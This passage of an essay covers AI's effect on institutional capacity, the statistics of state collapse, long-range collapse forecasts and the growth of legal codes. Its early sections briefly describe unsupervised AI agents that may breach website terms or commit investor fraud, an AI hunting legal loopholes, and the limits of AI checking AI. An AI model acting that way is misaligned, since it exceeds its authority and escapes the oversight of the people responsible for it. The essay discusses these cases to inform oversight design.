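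Dickinson can answer that a hasty statute that sets the wrong rule is no better than a slow court. His argument is strong for false accusations and faulty products, because these harms are common and money can repair much of the damage. It fails for an engineered epidemic, because money could not compensate the victims and the developer could not pay the damages anyway. In such cases a legislature has to act on a forecast, even if the forecast is poor.

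Case law also depends on defendants who care about losing. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder instructs AI agents and then leaves them unsupervised. One agent collects data from websites, perhaps in breach of their terms of use. Another prepares forecasts for investors that may amount to fraud. The agents are not legal persons, and holding the founder liable for what they did is not straightforward. Courts could order somebody to disable an agent or confiscate its assets, but Kolt doubts that such threats would necessarily deter the agent, because its motives may differ greatly from those of a person or company. A clear rule making the founder liable would solve much of this, at least while founders can still switch their agents off.

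### AI as extra management capacity

The start-up's agents give institutions more work, but AI could also help with that work. Kolt expects AI to use law, for instance by making contracts, and also to produce and enforce it. In 2023 a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation, and AI agents could search for tax evasion or fraud in government payments. If they did this well, they would raise management capacity. An agency could read every complaint instead of a sample, draft several versions of a rule and monitor whether the chosen one works. In terms of Ashby's principle of requisite variety, it could respond in more distinct ways. AI's ability to read ordinary documents also weakens one of Bar-Yam's reasons for doubting that a computer could plan a city's food supply.

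AI is less certain to improve forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay, predicts that they will be proved wrong. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI may still make forecasts cheaper, but it won't give governments much more warning.

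Their account of adoption creates a bigger problem for the hopeful view. If organisations take decades to adopt AI, courts and regulators will too, while the people who bring disputes to them can start using it immediately.

In the earlier queueing example, a court that could decide 100 cases a month and received 99 took a month on average to decide each one. If AI raises the court's capacity to 120 and filings stay the same, the average time falls to about a day and a half. But lawyers and their clients have AI too. If they file a fifth more cases, the average rises to 25 days, and nearly all the benefit is gone. If they file a quarter more, the court can't keep up. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor report that productivity gains in legal services and scientific research already tend to feed such arms races, with little value to society.

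But equal tools don't always produce a stalemate. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws, and a scanner that anyone can buy finds 90 of them. If the hospital scans first and repairs those 90, an attacker with the same scanner finds nothing, but if the attacker scans first, he has 90 ways in. The outcome depends on who acts first and who has better access, which explains why fuzzers favoured defenders. A court can't decide cases before they arrive, so it has no such advantage over litigants, but it can change its procedures, for example by charging more for repeated filings or limiting the length of filings.

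AI therefore adds usable capacity where an institution can act before its opponents or control how much work they send it. Tax offices and software companies are well placed to do one or the other, but small hospitals and schools often aren't. *Into the next generation of digital protection* (2025) proposes using protective AI against hostile AI, along with standards for redundancy and recovery and a "kill switch" under human control. These additions matter because the protective AI will sometimes fail to stop an attack.

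### Checking a manager that nobody understands

A ministry that uses AI to handle more than its staff can understand has the new problem of managing the AI. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to make as much money as it legally could. Schneier expected it to find loopholes that people would never notice. A second AI might notice them, but somebody would have to check that AI too.

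People can often check work that they could not do themselves in the time available. For example, if AI decides 10,000 claims a month at a benefits office, staff can pick 200 at random and decide them again without seeing the AI's answers. They redo only 2 per cent of the work and don't need to understand how the AI reasons. If 2 per cent of the AI's decisions are wrong, they should find about four errors. If that rises to 6 per cent, they should find about twelve and know that something has changed.

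Checking a sample of decisions works for common errors that a person can recognise. But a single disastrous decision has only a 2 per cent chance of being in the sample, and nobody can redo a ten-year economic plan to see whether it was right. Narayanan and Kapoor point to nuclear reactors, where narrow automatic tools do tasks that people are too slow to do, while people control the overall system. Institutions can use this arrangement widely, as long as they do not delegate decisions whose errors they could not detect.

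Using one AI to check another is cheaper, but it adds less protection than it seems to. If an AI decides one claim in 50 wrongly and a reviewing AI catches nine errors in ten, only one decision in 500 is still wrong, provided the two AIs fail independently. Kolt thinks they often won't. Only a few companies make leading models, so an agent that drafts a statute and an agent that helps to judge cases under it may run on the same model and make the same mistakes. The result would be what he calls a "legal monoculture". A government could buy its checker from a different company, but competing companies may have trained their models on similar material.

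AI may also influence the rules that apply to it. Kolt gives the example of the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models. The document credits several Claude models along with five employees, and says the models often supplied first-draft text. Anthropic decides what the document contains, so this is evidence that AI can influence its own rules, not that it governs itself. A legislature that received AI-written drafts would have less control over the result than Anthropic does if its members could no longer judge those drafts.

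### Keeping people able to judge

Most contributors to *The Essays*, from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, mainly worry that people will let AI do their thinking and lose control over their own decisions. This expert opinion is consistent with Hartzog and Silbey's argument about lost skills, but it doesn't measure the loss.

Whether people keep their skills depends partly on how they use AI. A doctor who reaches a diagnosis and then asks a chatbot for a second opinion still practises diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 12 per cent of American doctors used AI this way, and they note that even unreliable AI helps catch errors. A doctor who asks the chatbot first gets less practice and may find it harder to notice when the answer is wrong.

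The monthly check in the benefits office also keeps some caseworkers in practice, but only a few. If one person can decide 100 claims a month, the work once needed 100 caseworkers and the check needs two. Two people can notice that the AI has gone wrong, but they can't take over its work. Keeping ten would cost a tenth of the old wage bill, which is modest compared with the savings, and would leave enough experienced staff to train others within months. A legislature could make keeping them a condition of using the AI.

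Institutions also need time and money to introduce AI properly, and an overloaded one has neither. If the court with 99 filings a month gives up a tenth of its hearing time for a year to test an AI system and train its judges, it decides 90 cases a month and ends the year 108 behind. If the system then raises its capacity to 120 cases a month, the court clears that backlog in just over five months. But if filings have also risen by a fifth because lawyers adopted AI sooner, clearing the backlog takes seven and a half years.

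## What past collapses and survivals allow us to infer

A court that needs seven and a half years to clear its backlog will succeed only if nothing worse happens in the meantime. History is the main evidence on how often something worse happens, and the obvious place to start is how long states have lasted.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis to premodern states, a method doctors use to study how the risk of death changes with age and engineers use to study when machines fail. The main data came from MOROS (Mortality of States), a dataset of state lifespans compiled by Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the sample contained 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and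 AD 1800, and the researchers compared it with 291 polities from the Seshat database.

The simplest possibility is that age makes no difference. Suppose every state has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending each year. The share still standing after *t* years is then

S(*t*) = e^(−0.005*t*)

The average state lasts 200 years, but short lifespans are the most common, and about 22 per cent of states end within their first 50 years. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) reports that an earlier study of 42 empires found a similar pattern, in which an empire was "just as likely to end at age 20 as age 200".

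Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. The risk stayed high but steady after that, so a few states lasted far longer than the rest. Few people live past 100, by contrast, because the human risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* explains. The pattern for states was similar in Europe, China and the early Americas. It also remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which often end in succession disputes, according to Bangladesh Post's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*.

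But the records may be missing many short-lived states. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state that lasted a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may class it as an uprising, as they might the eleven-year Commonwealth of England. A state that lasted 20 years also has only about a one-in-five chance of having existed at one of Seshat's century marks.

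In a simple example, every state has a true collapse risk of 0.5 per cent a year, and its chance of appearing in the data is 1 − e^(−*t*/100), where *t* is its lifespan in years. A state that lasted ten years has about a 10 per cent chance of inclusion, and one that lasted a century has a 63 per cent chance. A researcher who calculated the yearly risk from the recorded states would get 0.07 per cent at age 10, 0.25 per cent at age 50 and 0.45 per cent at age 200, with little change after that. The recorded states would therefore seem to become more fragile with age, even though the true risk is constant.

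Wand fitted a model of this kind to the real data and compared it with the ageing model, using a standard measure of fit. On MOROS the difference was too small to favour either model, while Seshat gave slightly stronger support to the ageing model. Wand presents this as a caution rather than a refutation. The caution is serious because new states are unusually safe if states age, but only appear safe if the data are missing early failures.

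### Old states, complex states and states that end

Even if states do age, growing complexity may not be the cause. Scheffer and colleagues list it as one possible mechanism, alongside environmental damage, inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population. We can't tell from a list of lifespans which explanation is right, because a state's age doesn't show how complex it is. A dynasty that seizes a working bureaucracy is complex from the start, while a small kingdom may last for centuries without becoming more complex.

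A simulation shows how states could weaken with age without any growth in administration. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) models the large states of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Farmers in the model support a warrior elite, which conquers land until distance or a strong neighbour stops it. The elite keeps growing even after conquest stops. When the number of warriors in any region reaches 85 per cent of what the region can support, the state splits in two and the halves fight a civil war.

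In Bennett's model, elites grow by 1.35 per cent a year, slowing as they approach their limit. Ignoring deaths in war and migration, an elite that starts at a third of its limit takes about 180 years to reach 85 per cent of it. This is close to the two centuries in the historical data, even though every state in the model is equally competent and none adds new offices. The model also accounts for much of the number, duration and location of real states. It shows that Tainter's mechanism isn't needed to explain why risk would rise with age, but it doesn't prove that surplus elites brought states down, because it uses assumed thresholds and historical dates for new technology.

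In Bennett's model, civil wars also spread states. When a state splits, each half rules from its own centre and can reach land that was too far from the old capital. The failure of individual states therefore helped large states cover most of the available farmland.

MOROS records when states ended, whether or not they collapsed. An entry may end because institutions disintegrated, but also because a rebel founded a new Chinese dynasty or because the Roman Republic became the Roman Empire, a change that hardly reduced Rome's complexity. CSER, Kemp's research centre, warns users in its guidance not to treat every ending as a disaster. It also describes a stricter version, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. This version excludes many changes of ruler but still includes conquests that changed little else.

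Kemp's dataset leaves out some of the most famous collapses, including those of the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui (Easter Island). These are among 30 polities that Kemp excluded because their dates were too uncertain or because it was unclear whether they were states. The exclusions are reasonable for a study of lifespans, but they make the dataset a poor guide to what happens when a complex society breaks down.

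Empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted 155 years on average, according to Kemp's interview with NZCity. This is the best hint that bigger states are more fragile. But a conqueror can assemble a huge empire quickly, as Alexander did, without giving it many lasting institutions. These empires may have been short-lived because they were large, or because their institutions were too simple for their size.

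There is also evidence that a long history of government helps societies rebuild. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* cites Francis Fukuyama's observation that the United States had far more success rebuilding Japan and Germany after the Second World War than building states from scratch. Japan adopted a new constitution, but its teachers, engineers and officials already knew how to run a modern country. A dataset of regimes would class post-war Japan as young, even though the experience it drew on for reconstruction predated the new regime.

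### What survived, and who gained

Archaeologists often object to the word "collapse" because it suggests that whole peoples vanished. *Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee partly in answer to Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, emphasised how people in famous cases moved, reorganised and carried on. Guy Middleton's *Understanding Collapse* (2017) made a similar argument. In the southern Maya lowlands, kings stopped raising monuments and people left many of the great cities during the ninth and tenth centuries. But cities further north flourished later, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

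Much of this dispute is about what collapsed. The end of Maya royal courts and cities was a collapse under Tainter's definition, even though McAnany, Yoffee and Middleton are right that Maya communities survived it. The disagreement is more substantial where the evidence for a collapse is poor.

A cultural change and a climate shift that seem to have happened together are weak evidence that one caused the other, and *Bucking the trend* (Plunkett and Swindles, 2022) criticises the habit of blaming climate on that basis. It studies a remote upland site in the north of Ireland, where one might expect bad weather to drive farmers away, and finds extended occupation through the climate swings of the past thousand years. The site shows that a hard climate and a marginal location were not enough to end settlement, though one site can't show that climate rarely mattered.

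The history of the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest can be read as evidence of either fragility or adaptability. They went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, in which population and maize farming declined and violence rose. *Resilience* reports that each recovery was slower than the one before. Scientists call this "critical slowing down" and take it as a warning that a system is losing resilience. Yet Pueblo people still live in New Mexico and Arizona, and four crises are too few to show whether slower recovery usually comes before collapse.

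In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp asks who benefited from the states that fell. He calls large, exploitative hierarchies "Goliaths". Noema's *Humanity's Endgame* summarises his view that autocracy and social complexity make Goliaths look strong but conceal weaknesses. Kemp argues that many of their subjects were better off when the tax collectors left and they could return to farming. He points out that people became taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. Historians may miss this because most records come from emperors, nobles and other literate people, who had the most to lose. The forum post *The people's history of collapse* also discusses this bias.

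Better health among later generations, as shown by their greater height, is good evidence that life without the empire could be decent. It is weaker evidence that the collapse was good for people, because it leaves out those who died in the wars, famines and epidemics. Survivors may also have eaten better because fewer people shared the land.

Kemp told NZCity that societies handle outside shocks fairly well at first but weaken as inequality rises, and he called inequality "the master variable behind crisis and collapse". Resilience cites one calculation that put inequality in the late western Roman Empire at three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. Roman makes the strong objection that class conflict and elite mismanagement exist throughout a society's life, so a historian who blames a collapse on the conflict just before it is cherry-picking. Kemp's answer depends on inequality growing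 over time, which researchers could test if they had inequality estimates for the same states at several ages, including states that survived.

Kemp's reading of the past is hopeful about life after a state collapses, but he expects a modern collapse to be far worse. All societies now belong to one economic system, without enough independent places to fall back on, and most people can't return to farming. He told Carrington (2025), in *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, that nobody can put a date on doomsday, and said he was pessimistic about the future but "optimistic about people".

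### Do frequent shocks make people more resilient?

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison of recoveries, and it covers populations rather than states. It compares 154 downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years, using radiocarbon dates as a rough index of population because more people generally leave more datable remains. A downturn began when the index fell significantly below expected growth.

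They scored each downturn on two scales. Let *b* be the index at the start of the downturn, *x* its lowest value and *e* its value at the end. Then

resistance = 1 − 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b*| + |*b* − *x*|)

resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

If the index falls from 100 to 60 and recovers to 90 by the end, resistance is about 0.43 and resilience 0.6. The median resilience in the study was 0.64, so populations typically regained most of what they had lost. But the median downturn lasted 98 years, so many people lived their whole lives during one.

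Populations with more frequent downturns withstood later ones better and recovered more fully. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. Riris and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which farming made people more vulnerable, but repeated trouble may have taught them to store food, share knowledge and manage their land. If so, this strongly supports the adaptive view, and it fits the experience of industries that learn from frequent small failures.

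The measure of frequency weakens this result. It divides the number of downturns a region had experienced so far by the length of the current downturn. If a region's fifth downturn lasts 50 years, its frequency score is 100 per thousand years, but if it lasts 500 years, the score is only 10. Shorter downturns therefore get higher frequency scores. They also leave less time for a population to decline, so the measure itself may produce part of the association.

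Riris and colleagues also left out regions with no reported downturns, and the cause of 65 of the 154 downturns is unclear. Their index can't distinguish an empire from a group of villages, so a region could score well even if every state in it had fallen. The study is good evidence that human populations usually recover, but its explanation of why they do is more tentative, and it provides little evidence about whether complex institutions helped.

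### Turning survival into a probability

No *global* collapse has ever happened, if that means a breakdown in which the world can no longer feed and shelter most people. One way to turn such a clean record into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed in the eighteenth century. It treats each period as a trial with the same unknown chance of disaster, *p*, and starts by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* periods without a disaster, the average value of *p* is

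∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The difficult part is deciding which periods to count.

| Centuries that count | *n* | Chance of global collapse in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| All those of our species | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Those since the early states | 50 | 1.9% |
| The industrial ones | 2 | 25% |
| Those with advanced AI | 0 | 50% |

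Every row uses the same evidence, that no global collapse has occurred. The thousandfold difference between the highest and lowest figures comes from the choice of reference class, the set of cases a forecaster treats as comparable. The 50 per cent in the last row comes entirely from the starting assumption.

With only two centuries, the 25 per cent comes largely from assumptions. Another common starting assumption, which puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and 1, lowers it to about 17 per cent. Keeping Laplace's assumption but counting the two centuries as 200 separate years raises the chance of a collapse within the next hundred years to 33 per cent. With 50 centuries, switching to years raises the chance only from 1.9 to 2.0 per cent.

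For most of the past 5,000 years, a failure in Mesopotamia couldn't spread to the Americas. Humanity's survival through those centuries is therefore little evidence that a connected world is safe from collapse, even though including them adds more data. The long record is still relevant to dangers that don't depend on links between societies, such as volcanic eruptions.

But people in the industrial centuries inherited writing, government and farming from earlier ones, so starting the count in about 1800 discards evidence about how people solve problems. People will choose a long record if they think those abilities matter most, or a short one if they worry most about global links. Laplace's rule can't settle the disagreement, because its result depends on *n*, the length of the record, which is what they disagree about.

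The risk is very different for individual states. At the 0.5 per cent yearly risk from the earlier example, a state has about a 39 per cent chance of ending within a century, even if the risk of global collapse is only 2 per cent. Whether people call history a record of failure or survival depends mostly on whether they are counting states or the species.

### Why a clean record can mislead

Laplace's rule also assumes that the forecaster could have seen a different result, which is false for human extinction. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was tiny or people were very lucky. Some philosophers conclude that survival is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction. Others answer that people are more likely to exist at a late date in a safe world, so survival is some evidence that the risk is low. A global collapse that left survivors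 would raise this problem less sharply because they could record it, though they might have fewer historians and would probably have fewer descendants to read the record.

The endings of past societies are less independent of one another than they appear in a table. Several connected kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean, for example, fell over decades around 1177 BC. If a dataset lists eight kingdoms that ended in one linked crisis, they provide closer to one independent observation than eight. A statistical test that treats them as eight will overstate the certainty of its result.

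Drawing inferences from past collapses is even harder for the modern world because it is a single case. When a premodern state fell, its neighbours could take in refugees, occupy its land or copy what had worked there. Because outside help was available in those recoveries, even a perfect record of them wouldn't show what happens if every possible helper is in trouble at once. That possibility is the worry behind Hanson's warning about an integrated world.

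The assumption of a constant risk matters most for AI. Imagine that the risk of global collapse was 0.1 per cent a century for 48 centuries and then rose to 10 per cent for the last two. The chance of getting through all 50 without a collapse is

0.999⁴⁸ × 0.9² ≈ 0.77

A clean record would be the most likely result, and applying Laplace's rule to it would give a forecast of 1.9 per cent for the next century. If the risk stayed at its new level, the true risk would be about five times higher. But the long record may overstate the risk from familiar plagues and famines, because medicine and early warning have removed some old dangers.

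Lindy's law says that the longer something non-perishable has lasted, the longer we should expect it to last. Taleb generalized it from Albert Goldman's idea that New York comedians could judge their future on television from how much exposure they had already had. The law implies that the oldest institutions are the safest, whereas Scheffer's states were more likely to end as they aged, until the risk levelled off. Roman doubts both this rule and Gott's estimate of humanity's future because recent change has been so fast.

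### Has complexity already peaked?

Instead of assuming that the past rate continues, a forecaster can fit a curve to history and extend it. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, does this with 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire about 700,000 years ago to AI, which he dates to 2023. He treats them as equally important and estimates the complexity each one added from the time before the next:

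Δ*C* = *I* / Δ*T*

Here *I* is the importance, which is the same for every milestone, and Δ*T* is the gap in years. If *I* is 1, fire scores 1/400,000, because language followed 400,000 years later. The 1995 milestone, the internet and genome sequencing, scores 1/28, or about 0.036.

Modis then fits a bell-shaped curve to the first 13 scores, plotted by milestone number rather than date. The curve is the slope of a logistic function, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The curve peaks between milestones 13 and 14, around the arrival of AI. It gives AI a score of roughly 0.037, which implies that the next milestone will come 27 years later, around 2050. Modis expects that milestone to include bioengineering and quantum computing and to add less complexity than AI.

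The predicted decline comes entirely from the choice of a curve that has to decline. The fit has an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect, but the first nine scores are all close to zero, and almost any curve that starts low and rises steeply would match them. The last few scores determine where the peak falls. They come from gaps of 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and no score is lower than the one before it.

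Small changes in dating can also change the result substantially. Modis puts AI in the same milestone as big data and social media, both of which were well established before 2023. If he had dated this milestone to 2012, when neural networks made a breakthrough in image recognition, the last gap would shrink to 17 years and the last score would rise to 0.059. That is more than 50% above the top of his curve, so a new fit would probably put the peak later.

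The choice of milestones has a similar effect. Modis puts electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane in one milestone, but the transistor, the internet and AI in three separate ones. Recent inventions often look more distinct than old ones. A historian in 2500 might combine all three under "computing", which would remove most of the recent acceleration and leave no peak to explain. Modis had scientists and other reputable sources check the list, but people living now may all share this bias.

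Even if the curve is right, complexity may not be about to fall. Modis defines each score as an *increase* in complexity, so lower scores mean that complexity is growing more slowly. On his fitted curve, total complexity when the scores peak is only half of what it will eventually reach. He gets a decline in complexity itself by switching to a definition from physics, the rate at which entropy grows, which is very different from the number of roles, rules and links in a society.

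Modis notes that the yearly growth of world population resembles his curve but comes 23 to 25 years earlier, about the time a newborn takes to grow up. He says this does not prove causation. Any two single-humped curves of similar width will line up if one is shifted far enough, so the match adds little evidence. He describes the milestone method as approximate and calls the future course of complexity an open question. His paper is more useful for showing how much a long-range forecast depends on the choice of curve than for judging whether AI comes at the peak.

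### Data that could separate the readings

Kemp hopes to improve MOROS by separating real collapses from changes of elite, and by recording the causes and consequences of each ending. A palace coup would then no longer count as evidence of fragility. Researchers would also need to record the crises that states survived. If they study only the droughts that preceded a collapse, drought will look deadly no matter how many droughts states survived.

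For a fair test, researchers could use tree rings to find severe droughts without knowing what happened to the states they hit, then estimate how complex each state had been a generation earlier. If complexity causes fragility, more complex states should do worse than simpler states of the same age in droughts of similar severity. If complexity is how societies adapt, the more complex states should do better. Invasions are harder to use, because a rich and complex state may attract stronger enemies.

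The test also needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on complexity. Counting lost government offices would make complex societies look fragile almost by definition, because simpler societies have fewer to lose. Skeletons, house sizes and signs of violence could show how ordinary people fared. Researchers would also need this evidence to assess Kemp's argument about who benefits from collapse, and they would have to count the people who died as well as the survivors.

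The most useful comparison for a connected world would be between states in busy trade networks and more isolated ones. If trade links mainly bring help, connected states should come through local droughts better. If the links mainly spread failure, they should end close together in time more often than a shared climate can explain. Both patterns could appear in the same network.

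## What the long growth of law shows

Most past states left too little evidence for a comparison of that kind, but many left their laws. Law is a large part of what Tainter means by organisation, since it limits what people may do and helps strangers know what to expect of one another. Historians can follow its growth for almost four thousand years, and for the past few decades researchers have counted its words.

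Legal systems have survived better than states. Some have grown to many millions of words, and people still marry, sue and pay taxes under them. But a legal system can keep working for people who can afford legal advice while failing everyone else, and a body of law can outlast the society that made it.

### Adding and cutting

The laws of Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon in the eighteenth century BC, cover a stone pillar a little over two metres tall. Modern editors divide them into 282 provisions, on matters such as theft, wages, divorce and badly built houses. Scribes kept copying them for more than a thousand years, long after Hammurabi's dynasty fell. But surviving Babylonian court records hardly ever cite them, so historians disagree about whether judges applied them.

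The Romans wrote their first collection of laws, the Twelve Tables, around 450 BC. According to Roman tradition, common citizens had demanded a written text because only the aristocrats who judged them knew the law. More than four centuries later, the historian Livy still called the Tables the source of all Roman law, but he complained about the immense heap of statutes added since.

By the fifth century AD, Roman judges also had to deal with imperial decrees and jurists' conflicting commentaries. In 426 the emperors told judges to rely on five named jurists, following the majority when they disagreed and Papinian if there was a tie. This let judges finish a case without settling whose view was better.

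A century later the emperor Justinian ordered a commission to reduce the jurists' writings to a single work, the Digest. In the decree that brought it into force in 533, he reported that the commission had read nearly 2,000 books with more than three million lines and had kept about 150,000 lines, a cut of 95 per cent. These are round numbers from a ruler praising his own project, but the commission clearly threw out most of what it read. Its work is the classic example of codification, which replaces scattered laws with one ordered text and often cuts much of the old material. The law soon began growing again, and Justinian himself later issued well over a hundred new laws.

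The Prussian code of 1794 had more than 19,000 provisions because its drafters tried to settle every likely dispute in advance. Until 1798, judges had to send doubtful questions about its meaning to a government commission. The French Civil Code of 1804 had only 2,281 articles, and its drafters accepted that they could not foresee everything. It forbids judges to refuse to decide a case because the law is silent or unclear. In terms of Ashby's principle, the French left judges to work out some of the responses as cases arose, instead of trying to write them all down beforehand as the Prussians had.

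These numbers show that a later code can be much shorter than an earlier one, but we can't use them to plot the growth of law. The Prussian code also covered crime, government and the duties of nobles and peasants, most of which French law dealt with elsewhere, and a provision can be one sentence or a whole page.

Areas of law remain connected even when their rules are sorted into separate codes. In 1989 France set up a commission to arrange its existing law into codes by a standard method. Boulet, Mazzega and Bourcier (2011), in *A Network Approach to the French System of Legal codes*, examined 52 French codes and found that all but one were linked to another code. Among those 51, about 42 per cent of all possible pairs were linked, so the average code was linked to more than 20 others. A single citation in either direction counted as a link, so the figure may exaggerate how much the codes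 depend on one another. Still, a lawyer who knows only one code will often miss relevant rules in others.

A lot of law also disappears without any major codification. Koniaris, Anagnostopoulos and Vassiliou (2015), in *Network Analysis in the Legal Domain*, collected the European Union's official legal documents from 1951 to July 2013. Their network includes 115,105 regulations, directives, decisions and other items of legislation, but only 36,330 (32 per cent) were still in force. Koniaris and colleagues treated every item without a stated expiry date as permanent, so the share still in use may have been lower.

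Roman law is the best example of law that outlived the political order it served. The last western emperor lost his throne in 476. Thirty years later the Visigothic king Alaric II issued a shortened version of Roman law for his Roman subjects in Gaul and Spain. Justinian's commission compiled the Digest in Constantinople, where the eastern empire still stood, and scholars in Bologna began to teach it in the late eleventh century. Parts of Germany applied an adapted Roman law until a new civil code replaced it in 1900, many centuries after the western empire's armies, taxes and provinces had vanished.

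In the meantime western Europe had lost most of its professional jurists, and its courts worked with simpler rules. Legal complexity collapsed there, then grew again from a stored text, the Digest. People who see complexity as adaptive can fairly count the Digest among the solutions that outlast a state, like the writing and coins that Italy kept after Rome fell. But it didn't help people in seventh-century Gaul who needed a trained judge. The example also involves a selection effect, as with the short-lived states missing from the datasets. Medieval knowledge of the full Digest comes largely from one sixth-century manuscript, and many other peoples' laws have not survived at all.

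### Measuring legal complexity

Governments now store their laws electronically, so researchers can measure them in much more detail. The simplest measure is length in words. Another is hierarchy, the number of titles, chapters, sections and subsections in a text. Cross-references matter too, because someone who reads "as defined in section 12" has to look up section 12.

If every section of a statute refers to three others, a reader who follows all the references for two steps reads up to 13 sections (1 + 3 + 9). With four references in each section, the maximum rises to 21 (1 + 4 + 16), so a third more references can mean over 60 per cent more reading. In real statutes, many references lead to the same few sections, which reduces the work.

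None of these counts measures the burden on the person who must comply. Suppose one rule tells bakers to store cream safely, and another lists permitted temperatures, times and containers over two pages. The first is far simpler by every count, but a baker may have to pay an adviser to learn what an inspector will accept, whereas the second takes ten minutes to read. A baker's burden includes finding the rules that apply, understanding them, obeying them and being penalized for honest mistakes, and a longer text can reduce parts of that burden.

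### Growth since the 1990s

Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, measured federal statutes in the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. They represented each year's statutes as a network, in which the parts of the statutes are points and the cross-references are links. Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Law Over Time*, added regulations, the detailed rules that government agencies issue under powers from the legislature, and covered 1998 to 2019. The table takes its statute figures from the first paper and its regulation figures from the second. The last column shows how long the text would take to double at the average growth rate for the period.

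| Body of law | Words at start and end (millions) | Growth in words | Growth in structural parts | Growth in cross-references | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes, 1994–2018 | 14.0 to 21.2 | 51% | 83% | 53% | 40 years |
| German statutes, 1994–2018 | 4.5 to 7.4 | 64% | 34% | 81% | 34 years |
| US regulations, 1998–2019 | 43.9 to 84.3 | 92% | 91% | 159% | 22 years |
| German regulations, 1998–2019 | 3.9 to 5.4 | 39% | 29% | 41% | 44 years |

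Both countries already had fully developed legal systems in 1994, so the growth since then was not the early growth of a young state. To handle new material, American legislators mainly divided their statutes into more parts, while German legislators mainly added cross-references. Katz and colleagues suggest that the two techniques are substitutes. With either one, readers more often have to combine information from several places.

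Germany also tried to cut its law. The number of federal acts rose from about 1,550 in 1994 to more than 1,800 in 2005, before legislators deliberately cut it back to about 1,550 by 2011. Coupette and colleagues list eight clean-up statutes from 2006 alone. By 2018 there were about 1,600 acts, hardly more than in 1994, but the average act was more than 50% longer, so there was far more law to read.

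Katz and colleagues wanted to find out which subjects had grown, but the law's official headings can combine unrelated subjects. Title 42 of the United States Code, for example, includes social security, energy policy and space activities. They instead grouped chapters using an algorithm that simulates a reader following cross-references at random. It puts chapters in the same group if such a reader would tend to stay among them. The researchers ran it 1,000 times for each year and kept chapters together only if they were grouped in at least 95 per cent of the runs. They then traced each group from year to year through the text it retained.

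Law on social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest in both countries. Taxes, environmental protection and immigration also grew strongly, while a few subjects shrank, such as German law on war restitution. Katz and colleagues conclude that the main driver was the expansion of the welfare state, backed by higher taxation. This fits the idea that people add rules to solve problems, since a pension scheme needs rules about who qualifies and who pays. But the 20 largest groups, which cover many other subjects too, account for about 80 per cent of the growth in Germany and only about half in the United States. These figures therefore don't show that welfare and tax made up most of the growth in American statutes.

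A study of statutes alone also misses most American federal law. In 2019 regulations contained about four times as many words as statutes, up from about three times in 1998. In each of the ten largest American subject groups, regulations accounted for at least 80 per cent of the net growth. Congress has left much of the detail to agencies, which have more staff and expertise. This increases the government's management capacity, but elected representatives decide less of the detail.

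American federal statutes and regulations totaled about 106 million words in 2019. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need three and a half years to read them, compared with about two years for the 1998 version. These figures exclude state law, local law and court decisions.

Nobody has to read all of the law, and new references tend to lead to sections that are already well known. By 2019, 2,719 other sections referred to the section on public access to government records. Coupette and colleagues infer that the difficulty of navigating the law grows more slowly than the number of references. In Germany, though, the most prominent sections refer to more and more other sections. The section listing tax-free income, for example, refers to 88 others, and 46 refer to it. Coupette and colleagues counted only references in common formats to particular sections, so these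 figures leave out some links.

Koniaris and colleagues point out that networks with a few such hubs usually tolerate the random loss of a part but are vulnerable to the loss of a hub. Law is less fragile than this comparison suggests, because its parts are mostly not tightly coupled. An electrical fault can spread in seconds, but a contradiction between two statutes may do no harm until somebody relies on one of them, and a court can often resolve it before it affects many others. This loose coupling is probably a large part of why legal systems have grown so much without breaking. Power grids and financial markets are more tightly coupled, which is a good reason not to expect the same of them.

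Automation could remove some of this protection. Sahoo observes in *Law, Complexity, and the Political Economy of Legal Complexity* that people increasingly build rules directly into software. If a benefits office built a faulty rule into its software, it could refuse thousands of claimants before a court heard the first case.

### Does more law make people poorer?

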